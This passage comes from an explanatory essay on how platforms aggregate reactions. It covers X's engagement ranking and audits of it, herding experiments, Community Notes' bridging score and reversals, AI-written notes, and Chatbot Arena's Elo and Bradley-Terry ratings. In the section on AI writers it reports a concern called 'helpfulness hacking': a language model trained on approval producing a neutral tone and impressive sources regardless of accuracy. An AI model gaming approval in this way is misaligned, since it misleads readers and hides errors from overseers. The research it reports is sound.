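The same imbalance can enter a prediction model without any explicit count. Training reduces the total prediction error over all recorded signals, so if each signal has the same weight, a person who sent twenty has twenty times the influence of a person who sent one. A model that knew nothing about the viewer would learn from the hundred people above to give a quarrel a 69 per cent chance of being the next choice. Developers could instead give each person's signals a total weight of one, and the model would then learn a probability of 10 per cent. That would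 describe the average person better but predict the next click less accurately, because most clicks come from heavy users.

### A separate ranking for each user

An election has to produce one result for everybody, but a feed can show quarrels to ten users and photos to the other ninety. If the feed predicted each user's preferences perfectly, and nobody minded what other people saw, there would be much less disagreement to resolve.

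Real predictions rely heavily on what similar users did, so personalisation works best for the people who send the most signals. Suppose the model counts the pooled pattern of 69 per cent for quarrels as ten earlier choices by the user. After one photo choice, the predicted chance of a quarrel is 6.9/11, or 63 per cent. Four photo choices bring it below half, and twenty bring it down to 23 per cent. The ninety people who react once a day would therefore see quarrels first for several days, although nearly everyone like them prefers photos.

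*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports an audit of X during the 2024 US presidential election that found signs of a shared component in users' personal feeds. Researchers ran 1,120 synthetic accounts with different political leanings and compared the For You feed with the chronological feed of followed accounts. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for accounts of every leaning, which personal taste would not explain. It amplified toxic posts by 80 per cent for left-leaning accounts but had no clear effect on them for right-leaning accounts. Because synthetic accounts have no tastes of their own, the audit measures how the system responds to a given pattern of behaviour, not whether real users would have welcomed the result.

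Authors also face the combined reactions of all users, because they publish each post once for everybody. If the feed personalised perfectly and each reaction in the example came from one visit, quarrels would top the screen on 200 of 290 visits. An author who wants attention would have good reason to write quarrels, even though nine users in ten never want to see one. X also applies the same basic formula, with the same weights, to people who reply because they enjoyed a post and people who reply because it annoyed them.

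### How early votes shape later ones

The statistical results in the previous section concern votes that people cast without seeing the current tally. Two large experiments measured what happens when people do see it.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where each person could also see how often earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with zero downloads, so any lasting differences between them came from chance and from people's reactions to one another.

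Download counts made success more unequal, with bigger hits and more failures, and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were stronger in the second half of the study, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (Watts, 2007) describes a song that ranked 26th among the participants who saw no counts, but finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five among the participants who saw no counts had only a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a world with visible counts. Still, the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

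In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single vote on a news site whose readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave an upvote to 4,049 new comments chosen at random and a downvote to another 1,942, and left the rest of the 101,281 comments in the study alone. The first person to view a comment with an artificial upvote was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. By the end, these comments had scores 25 per cent higher on average and were 30 per cent more likely to reach a score of ten or more. Artificial downvotes had no significant effect on the final score, because they attracted extra upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting them. Mistaken upvotes and downvotes therefore don't cancel out.

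D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, separated the effect of an item's position from that of its displayed popularity. Participants picked one of ten news articles on each of four political topics. The researchers randomised the order of the articles and showed 204 of the 370 participants randomly assigned like and share counts. In this group, the top article received 17.8 per cent of clicks and the bottom one 7.8 per cent. The article with the most likes received 21 per cent and the one with the fewest 7.2 per cent. The researchers had widened the gaps between the counts to make them easy to notice, and participants had to choose an article, so the effect on an ordinary feed could be smaller.

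These results undermine the assumption that more ballots bring the tally closer to what people want. If every pair of ballots has a correlation of ρ, then n ballots carry only as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand ballots are worth about 91 independent ones, and a million are worth about 100. The random sampling of Bhattacharyya and Dey would still estimate the recorded tally accurately. But the tally itself could have come out differently with the same voters and the same options, as it did in the eight music worlds.

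A popularity ranking can recover from a bad start, though slowly and incompletely. In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let a music chart develop and then secretly inverted it for some later visitors. Most songs kept much of their false popularity or unpopularity. The very best songs gradually climbed back, but visitors who saw the inverted chart downloaded fewer songs overall.

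Platforms can limit the effect by hiding counts, trying new posts in random positions, or giving more weight to clicks on items lower in the list. By D'Ignazi and colleagues' figures, a click at the bottom of the list would count 2.3 times as much as one at the top. This weighting corrects for position but not for displayed likes. X's code reserves a place around position 16 of the feed for a new post by a smaller author. This gives an unknown post a chance to be seen, but according to Mick, early likes help decide which new post gets the place, so the first few voters still have unusual influence.

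### What people click on and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. Engagement rankings rely almost entirely on revealed preferences. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that this reliance frustrates what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about which of one's desires to act on. For example, someone who reads every quarrel in their feed may wish to read fewer.

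Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the top tweets from 806 users' algorithmic feeds and, as a chronological feed, the latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They asked the users about each tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets also left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

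Users slightly preferred the engagement-based algorithm's selection overall, but not its selection of political tweets, the area that worries critics most. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, the result contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. Bridging, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree, is meant to avoid both hostility and one-sidedness.

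A 2026 study of 715 X users found a similar gap between engagement and personal values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein and colleagues measured how much each participant cared about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and rated the posts in that person's feeds on the same scale. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with posts because they disagree with them. A formula that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like then counts an angry reply as strong approval. Developers who train chatbots on users' reactions have the same difficulty telling what a reaction means.

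Field experiments have since tested whether ranking changes users' preferences as well as reflecting them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia, users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more active, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on views or on whom people followed. One plausible reason is that users keep following the same accounts, whose posts then appear in their chronological feed. The algorithmic ranking had changed the user behaviour that later rankings would use as data.

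*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension that reordered the posts in their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up for some people and down for others. Seeing less of this material made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount.

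Engagement signals nevertheless have advantages. They require no extra effort from the user, arrive within seconds and exist for nearly everything a person reads. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) argues that platforms should rely less on engagement, but accepts that it is often an effective proxy for what people want. Users also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved them from ranked to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. A critic could reply that this evidence is partly circular, because time spent is itself a measure of engagement.

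The choice between clicks and surveys depends on whether the error in clicks is random or systematic. Suppose a platform wants to know what share of its users like political posts. A random survey of 100 people has a standard error of about five percentage points. A million independent clicks have a standard error of 0.05 points, but if people click on politics ten points more often than they want to read about it, the survey will usually be closer to the truth. However, clicks can give at least a rough idea of which of a million posts a particular user would enjoy, which a survey of 100 people cannot. Surveys therefore suit decisions about the ranking weights, which apply to everyone, while clicks are hard to replace for individual predictions.

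X already mixes the two kinds of signal to some extent. It sometimes places a survey in the feed, and its "not interested" button lets people object to a post directly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the heavy weight on such feedback in the 2023 formula, because it let users improve their feeds with a little effort, but warned that post authors could exploit the published weights. X has since begun labelling posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that predicted replies don't count towards the rank of a post with the reply label, although Mick could not confirm that the final switch was on.

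Stray and colleagues ask what a feed should optimise if not engagement, and one possible answer is to let each user decide. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built a browser extension with 78 values that users can promote or demote in their X feeds. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses the chosen values, and in tests it agreed with human annotators 81 per cent of the time about whether a value was present. In an experiment with 257 people, participants who could choose from the full library expressed what they wanted more precisely than those who had a single value system. By picking a value once, a user states a preference about thousands of future posts, which removes much of the effort of asking. However, the feed keeps applying an old choice until the user changes it.

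## Community Notes: a verdict recomputed as ratings arrive

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, applies bridging to corrections. Volunteer contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X, a note appears publicly under the post once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. Ratings keep arriving after that, and X regularly recomputes the verdict, so a note can disappear after many people have read it.

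The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They start by rating other people's notes and may write their own once their rating score reaches 5, according to an earlier version of that study, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). The score rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Every new note starts as "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. It may then become "Currently Rated Helpful", which makes it public, or "Currently Rated Not Helpful", and it can move back. Meta first built its own version on X's open-source algorithm, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), so the algorithm's properties matter beyond X.

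The pilot first used a supermajority rule, which required at least 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) notes that coordinated groups could abuse this rule, since enough like-minded raters could supply the 84 per cent alone. The authors replaced it with a model that estimates how much of a note's approval comes from its raters' viewpoints. In survey experiments, people of differing politics found the notes this model selected more helpful than those the supermajority rule selected.

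### Scoring agreement across camps

The ratings form a huge table with a row for each contributor and a column for each note, and most cells are empty. Matrix factorisation describes each contributor and each note with a few numbers, chosen so that together they reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. With "not helpful" as 0 and "helpful" as 1, the model is

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

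The global intercept μ reflects how generous ratings are overall, and the rater intercept iᵤ how generous the contributor is. The rater factor fᵤ and the note factor fₙ place the contributor and the note on the same scale of viewpoints. The predicted rating goes up when the two factors have the same sign and down when their signs differ. The note intercept iₙ is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

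Contributors who tend to rate the same notes alike end up with similar factors, even though the system isn't given labels for who is on the left or the right. The scale reflects whichever division explains most of the disagreement. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes this scale as a latent ideological dimension and compares it with independent measures of ideology in 13 countries.

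Training minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large parameters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. The penalty is therefore five times as heavy when the model explains ratings by a note's general merit (the intercept) as when it explains them by the note's appeal to a particular camp (the factor).

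Suppose that contributors on the left have a factor of +1 and those on the right −1, and that the global and rater intercepts add up to 0.3 for everyone. If these values stay fixed, a note's best-fitting factor and intercept can be computed directly from its ratings. The table shows them for three notes with ten ratings each.

| Note | Helpful on the left | Helpful on the right | Share helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
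|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Plain | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.49 |
| Untested | 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The usual display threshold in X's published guide has been 0.40, so only the plain note would appear, although it has the lowest share of helpful ratings. The left rates the partisan note 0.7 above the baseline of 0.3, and the right rates it 0.3 below. The note's intercept is close to the midpoint, 0.2, so nine people on the left together count for about as much as one on the right.

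The unequal penalty matters most for the untested note. Its ratings are also 0.7 above the baseline, but without ratings from the right, there is no way to tell whether the note is good or just appeals to the left. The fit with the lowest penalty attributes five times as much of the approval to the factor as to the intercept. Equal penalties would split the approval evenly and put the intercept at 0.35, close to the display threshold. The model thus treats one-sided approval as partisan until the other side has rated the note.

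However, the formula doesn't require approval from both camps. Ten unanimous approvals from people with a factor of 0.5 would give an intercept of 0.31, and ten from people with a factor of 0 would give 0.69. A note can therefore pass the threshold with approvals only from contributors whom the model places in the middle, at least until X applies its further checks.

### One person, one vote

This rule violates anonymity for any single note. Suppose the person on the right and one of the nine on the left swap their ratings of the partisan note. The note still has nine helpful ratings and one unhelpful one, but its intercept rises from 0.20 to 0.62, and X would display it. If only the person on the right changed their rating, the intercept would rise from 0.20 to 0.67, while a change by one person on the left would lower it only to 0.14.

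Anonymity does hold for complete rating histories. If two contributors swapped all their ratings, each would take on the other's factor and no verdict would change. Contributors' names and declared party membership therefore don't affect their influence. But their influence depends on their past behaviour and on who else has rated the note, so a rating from an under-represented camp counts for more. Community Notes gives extra influence to people whose approval the model would not have predicted, whereas a feed gives it to people who click a lot.

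Community Notes also deliberately departs from majority rule, so the partisan note stays hidden despite 90 per cent approval. One defence is that raters are volunteers who come across notes while browsing, so a majority of raters may differ greatly from a majority of users. Another is that a correction only persuades readers who don't dismiss it as the work of their opponents. The drawback is that accurate notes about divisive subjects can also stay hidden, because one camp has a motive to reject them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and concluded that the system's design leads it to moderate polarising content too little.

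Suppose another contributor in this example, more partisan than the rest of the left with a factor of 1.5, rates the partisan note. A "helpful" rating would bring its score to 0.21, but a "not helpful" rating would bring it to 0.25. When even a committed partisan dislikes the note, its estimated partisanship falls, and the model attributes more of the other approvals to merit. Under this formula, a contributor who likes a note can therefore help it more by rating it "not helpful", which cannot happen under the Borda count. The effect here is small, and a contributor would need to know their own factor to exploit it.

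Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails too, because rater factors are estimated from the ratings of all notes. New votes on a note about vaccines can shift contributors' factors, which can change the score of a note about taxes. For the same reason, X has to refit the model to the whole table of ratings and cannot just add up tallies from each server, as it could for the Borda count.

### When to display a note and when to stop counting

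A feed must always show something, but Community Notes can wait, because a post without a note is an acceptable default. In effect, a note needs about 10 ratings to gain helpful status and 5 to gain not helpful status, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Under one rule in Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a note is rejected if it has at least three raters on each side of the viewpoint scale, an average helpfulness of 0.4 or less on each side, and a combined average of 0.3 or less. Rejection under this rule, like helpful status, therefore requires agreement across viewpoints.

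X also delays notes that reach the threshold, which slows corrections but means fewer notes later lose their helpful status. Since March 2025 every such note has waited at least 30 minutes, during which contributors see a preview and can add ratings. A separate model predicts whether the note will later lose its status, based partly on the balance of ratings across viewpoints and on whether they arrived in a burst. If the model predicts that it will, the wait can last up to 180 minutes. Community Notes calibrated this model to delay at most 60 per cent of the notes that eventually keep their helpful status, up from 25 per cent.

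Contributors also acquire a reputation. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines a rater's score as

(s − 10h) / t

where t is the number of valid ratings, s is the number that matched the note's final status, and h counts the notes the person rated helpful although others strongly agreed that they were abusive. Someone with 15 matches in 20 valid ratings scores 0.75. A single approval of an abusive note would lower that to 0.25. The main model fits the table twice, and the second fit includes only people with a score of at least 0.66. Contributors must also have made at least ten ratings, and any notes they wrote must have done well enough.

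A rating counts as valid only if it is made before the verdict and within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes the rating data after that. These conditions stop people from building a reputation by copying known results, which limits the herding that visible votes cause on feeds. But contributors still gain reputation by anticipating the consensus, so someone who is right about facts that most others get wrong will lose influence.

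Self-selection remains a problem, since contributors mostly rate notes they happen to see. X's code therefore distinguishes volunteered ratings from those of a sampled population. Random sampling limits the influence of coordinated groups. If 200 out of 100,000 people coordinate, they could supply all 50 volunteered ratings of a note, but a random sample of 50 people would include only 0.1 of them on average.

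Finally, a note's status locks after two weeks, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). The lock stops people from campaigning indefinitely against old notes, but it also prevents later evidence from changing the verdict.

### Notes that disappear after display

Chuai and colleagues studied how stable these verdicts were between late 2022 and July 2024, using 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from more than 583,000 contributors. X displayed 43,782 of the notes (10 per cent), and 13,202 of those (30.2 per cent) later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about health or politics or came from an account with many followers, and less likely if it was about economics or science.

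To see how display affected voting, Chuai and colleagues counted ratings in 15-minute intervals from four hours before a note first appeared to four hours after. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event, then estimates the jump at the event and any change of slope afterwards. They compared each note with itself, which removes stable differences between notes. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3 per cent at display. The jump was 89.5 per cent for notes that later disappeared and 17.3 per cent for those that stayed. The design has no control group, and a note tends to cross the display threshold when its post is already attracting attention, so display may not have caused the whole jump.

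The researchers also compared each rater's voting history with that of the note's author. In the eight-hour window, 26.5 per cent of ratings came from people with similar histories, 7.9 per cent from people with opposed histories and the rest from people in between. They measured changes in helpful minus unhelpful ratings per note and interval:

| Raters | All displayed notes | Notes that stayed | Notes that disappeared |
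|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the author | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| In between | +0.139 | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Opposed to the author | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |

The new ratings were favourable on balance, even for notes that disappeared. Suppose that, after the plain note from the earlier example is displayed, six more people on the left rate it helpful and four more on the right rate it not helpful. It now has 14 helpful ratings out of 20. But the share of helpful ratings from the right has fallen to four in nine, and the note's score drops from 0.49 to 0.37, below the display threshold.

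Chuai and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without some of the ratings made after notes were displayed, using a copy that reproduced 99.8 per cent of the actual statuses. Removing the ratings from both similar and opposed raters substantially raised the scores of notes that had disappeared and slightly lowered those of stable notes. Removing only the opposed raters' ratings also raised scores, most of all for the notes that had disappeared, so this small group had a large effect on which notes remained visible.

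### Error or correction?

Chuai and colleagues argue that most reversals reflect polarised or strategic rating rather than poor notes. Earlier research had found that displayed notes were generally accurate, and raters between the two camps became more favourable after display. Opposed raters also marked down notes that cited high-quality sources. If these raters were mainly catching mistakes, they should have marked down well-sourced notes less.

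The counterfactual analysis is weaker evidence for this view than it appears, because it shows that opposed raters' ratings lowered the scores but cannot show that those ratings were wrong. These raters had become more negative, so removing their ratings was likely to raise the scores, and it also removed the people whose agreement a bridging rule is supposed to test.

Some reversals would happen even if every rater were honest and unbiased, because a note can cross the threshold by chance. Under a simpler rule that displays any note with at least 80 per cent approval, a note that 65 per cent of contributors would approve has a 26 per cent chance of qualifying after 10 ratings, and about a one in a thousand chance after 100. Checking the score repeatedly gives such a note several chances to qualify, and its score then falls as more ratings arrive. These reversals correct an early overestimate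 of approval, although the note may still have been accurate.

The 30.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often either the original verdicts or the reversals were wrong. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation. Independent fact-checkers could help determine which verdicts were right by judging a random sample of disappeared notes without knowing their status. The figure also predates X's longer delay of March 2025, which may have reduced the number of reversals.

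Some attempts to reverse verdicts are organised. Columbia Journalism Review describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy by an account called Shadow of Ezra. A note refuting the claim gained helpful status about three hours after it was proposed. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. Journalists at the Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. This doesn't prove that subscribers caused the reversal, since ordinary raters might have done so.

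The bridging rule protects much better against campaigns to promote a note than against campaigns to suppress one. A thousand votes from one camp mostly increase a note's factor, so displaying a false note requires support from people with different rating histories, while hiding an accurate one requires only enough disapproval from one side. X's account requirements, reputation scores and detection of rating bursts make suppression harder, but established contributors who sincerely oppose the note pass all these checks. If they also coordinate, the system has no clear way to distinguish manipulation from the disagreement it is meant to take into account.

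### AI writers and human raters

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, but people still provide the ratings that decide the notes' status. An independent tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows that the AI share of helpful notes peaked at 58.8 per cent on 5 May 2026. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme at SpaceXAI, report that the daily number of helpful notes from all writers rose by 86 per cent in the first year.

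Their own system, the Community Writer, writes most of the AI notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of helpful ones, but its notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings. It achieves this partly by deleting weak notes early. Every minute it checks the ratings of its pending notes, grouped by the raters' position on the viewpoint scale, and deletes any note that is unlikely to succeed. It can do this after only three ratings if its prediction is confident enough. This saves raters' time, but the first three or four raters can cause a note to be deleted before anyone else sees it.

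X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit based on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500. The quota discourages spam, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid subjects that divide the camps, because an accurate note lowers the hit rate if it has ten ratings and the camps never agree on it.

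Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using the ratings to train the language models that write notes, an approach they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Their reward model would predict how different types of contributor would rate a draft, whereas a standard one gives an answer a single score for everybody. The system would calculate the note intercept from these predicted ratings and reward the language model for drafts with a high intercept, so the rule that decides which notes to display would also shape how AI systems write them.

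X has applied a related idea in the Community Writer, which includes a version of the language model Grok that SpaceXAI trained on data about which notes contributors had found helpful. In data up to early May 2026, De and colleagues found that 14.1 per cent of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0 per cent of human-written ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because it covers all AI writers and they choose different posts from human writers.

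Training on approval also creates a risk that Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". If raters reward a neutral tone and impressive-looking sources, a language model may learn to produce them whether or not the note is accurate, and a higher helpful rate would hide the problem. Li and colleagues also worry that AI writers will converge on a bland, inoffensive style. They suggest rewarding novelty as well as predicted approval, so that the system keeps finding better ways to write notes. As AI notes become the majority, they will supply more of the data for later training, and the ratings will contain less information about alternatives that nobody proposed.

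A shortage of ratings now limits the system more than a shortage of drafts. Miller and colleagues found that 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had almost no chance of reaching helpful status, whatever their quality. The formula scores each note separately, so near-identical notes don't split the vote, but they do compete for the same raters. The Community Writer therefore submits a revised note only if it differs meaningfully from the original.

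Collaborative notes, which X introduced in February 2026, show how revision can leave a note with too few ratings. An AI system drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and the AI writes a new version, which starts with no ratings. De and colleagues found that final versions scored higher on average than first versions, yet only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes reached helpful status. Half of all collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all versions, and only 40.9 per cent of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some information forward by using the people who rated both versions to estimate how everyone else's opinion would have changed.

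Even with so many AI drafts, most false election claims in one recent sample had no note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (October 2026) reported on a study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard collected posts making false claims about the US midterm elections and found that 93.1 per cent had no note and only 13 had one. Elon Musk, X's owner, made at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

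NewsGuard's figure covers only claims that NewsGuard selected, so it doesn't measure coverage across the whole platform. It also combines three different failures. Contributors may never have proposed a note, a note may have received too few ratings, or enough people may have rated it without agreeing across camps. More AI writers could help in the first case and more raters in the second, but in the third the bridging rule keeps the note hidden. Researchers could use X's public data to distinguish these cases by checking which of the posts had a proposed note and how each camp rated it.

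## Chatbot Arena: a leaderboard updated from user votes

Chatbot Arena ranks many language models against each other, whereas Community Notes judges one note at a time. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models side by side, and picks the better one or declares a draw. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers and uses the vote to update a public ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founding paper, describes this leaderboard as one of the most referenced in the field.

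The site began in 2023 as a student project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena, and in January 2026 the company behind it shortened the name to Arena. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 the site had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly visitors. Angelopoulos also reported annualised revenue of more than $100 million. The company earns money by selling evaluations, including to developers whose models it ranks.

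According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names affect the ranking, so voters can't follow a brand or the current leader, as visitors to a music chart can, unless they recognise a model by its style. People can vote as often as they like, so frequent voters have more influence, as frequent users do on a feed.

### Why Elo depends on the order of votes

Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. Before each vote, the system predicts model A's chance of beating model B from their current ratings:

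E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(B) − r(A)) / 400))

Model A then gains K × (S − E) points, where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and B loses the same number. The constant K determines how far a single vote can move a rating. Suppose K is 32, both models start at 1000, and each wins one of two votes.

| Order of A's results | A after the first vote | A after the second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Win, then loss | 1016 | 998.5 |
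| Loss, then win | 984 | 1001.5 |

The first vote moves each rating by 16 points because the two models start with equal ratings. The second moves each by about 17.5 because the first winner, now rated higher, was favored to win again. Whether Model A finishes ahead or behind depends only on which vote came first.

Elo thus discounts old votes, much like exponential decay. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, better than a model whose weights are fixed. With K at 32 and evenly matched opponents, each new vote reduces the influence of earlier ones by almost 5 per cent, so the latest 15 votes determine about half of a model's rating. Even if the model never changes, its rating keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 50 points. Lowering K to 4 reduces the standard deviation to about 19 points, which is still more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

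### Refitting on every vote

Chatbot Arena replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model because Bradley-Terry ratings were more stable, according to Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. Both systems use the same curve to turn a difference in scores into a chance of winning, and a gap of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale equals about 174 Elo points. But Elo adjusts two ratings after each vote, whereas the site now fits all the scores at once to all the votes. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inclusion Arena* that the order of the votes therefore doesn't affect the scores. In the two-vote example, the models get equal scores in either order.

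Refitting also updates a model's score when later votes change the estimates of its opponents' strength. If B turns out to be stronger than it first seemed, every model that beat B earlier gets more credit. Anyone can repeat the calculation on the company's published votes, using the code released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

Each model has one score for the whole period, so the score is slow to reflect changes in the model. Suppose a model wins half of its first 10,000 votes, and its developer then improves it so that it wins 60 per cent against the same opponents. This is a gain of 70 points, but after 1,000 more votes the refitted score has risen by only about 6. The simplest remedy is to list each new version as a separate model. In 2024, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* also required third-party services to stay unchanged while they were on the leaderboard. In July 2026, the site recalculated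 the scores of one model, Claude Fable 5, on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The fit also pools votes from different years as if voters' preferences had stayed the same. Suppose model A beat B in 60 per cent of votes in 2024 and then left the site, and model C beats B in 60 per cent of votes in 2026. A and C get the same score, although nobody has compared them. If B writes long answers and voters have become less impressed by them, B may have been easier to beat in 2026. More votes between C and B would make C's score more precise without correcting this error.

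### Choosing which models to compare

A vote is most informative when the two models are evenly matched. If a model wins with probability p, the information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), so a vote on an even match gives almost three times as much information as a vote on a match that the favourite wins nine times in ten. The system in *Chatbot Arena* chose which pairs to show. Wang and colleagues' rival platform, which collects votes inside ordinary apps, gives each new model a few placement matches to find its approximate rating, then mostly compares models with similar ratings.

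Arena now gives each public model a roughly equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments, according to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. An April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave examples of these adjustments, including showing new and leading models more often, but the current version omits the examples. Every comparison includes at least one public model, and at least a fifth include only public models, so up to four fifths can include an unreleased one.

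The site weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that comparison occurs, to correct for uneven sampling. Arena says this keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates. In the colour example from the first section, the Bradley-Terry model ranks red first when every pair gets the same number of votes. If the site showed red against blue more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, blue would come first. Reweighting puts red first regardless of the sampling rates.

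Weighting every pair equally makes the ranking independent of the sampling rates, but the ranking still depends on which models are on the list. Without green, blue would lead. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, neither the rates nor the list would affect the ranking, apart from random error. If they don't, equal weighting is a reasonable choice of voting rule, rather than a way of finding the true order. It also gives votes on rare pairs more influence and, as Arena acknowledges, makes the scores less certain.

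### What a draw means

Between 30 and 40 per cent of the votes in three data sets from the site are draws. Elo treats a draw as half a win for each side. If one model has 1100 points and the other has 1000, a draw with K at 32 lowers the stronger model's rating by 4.5 points. This makes sense in chess, where a draw against a weaker player is a disappointing result. But if a visitor asks for the capital of France and both models answer "Paris", the draw is weak evidence of either model's ability.

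Tang and colleagues tested whether draws help to predict later votes. They went through about 160,000 votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings, and then repeated this without updating after draws. Ignoring draws in this way improved accuracy by a relative 3.0 per cent for Elo and 1.1 per cent for Bradley-Terry, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Omitting the same number of votes at random brought no improvement. The gains are small, and the effect on Arena's full refit could differ because the Bradley-Terry version in this test updated scores after each vote.

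The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 to grade the prompts in 3,000 of the votes for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Draws therefore seem to depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally good.

How draws are counted strongly affects the gaps between models. Suppose A wins 48 votes, B wins 12, and 40 are draws. Counting each draw as half a win gives A 68 per cent and a lead of 131 points. Ignoring draws gives A 80 per cent and a lead of 241. The first method measures the average benefit of choosing A over B for these prompts, while the second measures how often people prefer A when they notice a difference. If visitors began asking easier questions that produced more draws, the first method would shrink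 the gaps across the leaderboard even if no model had changed.

### Separating style from substance

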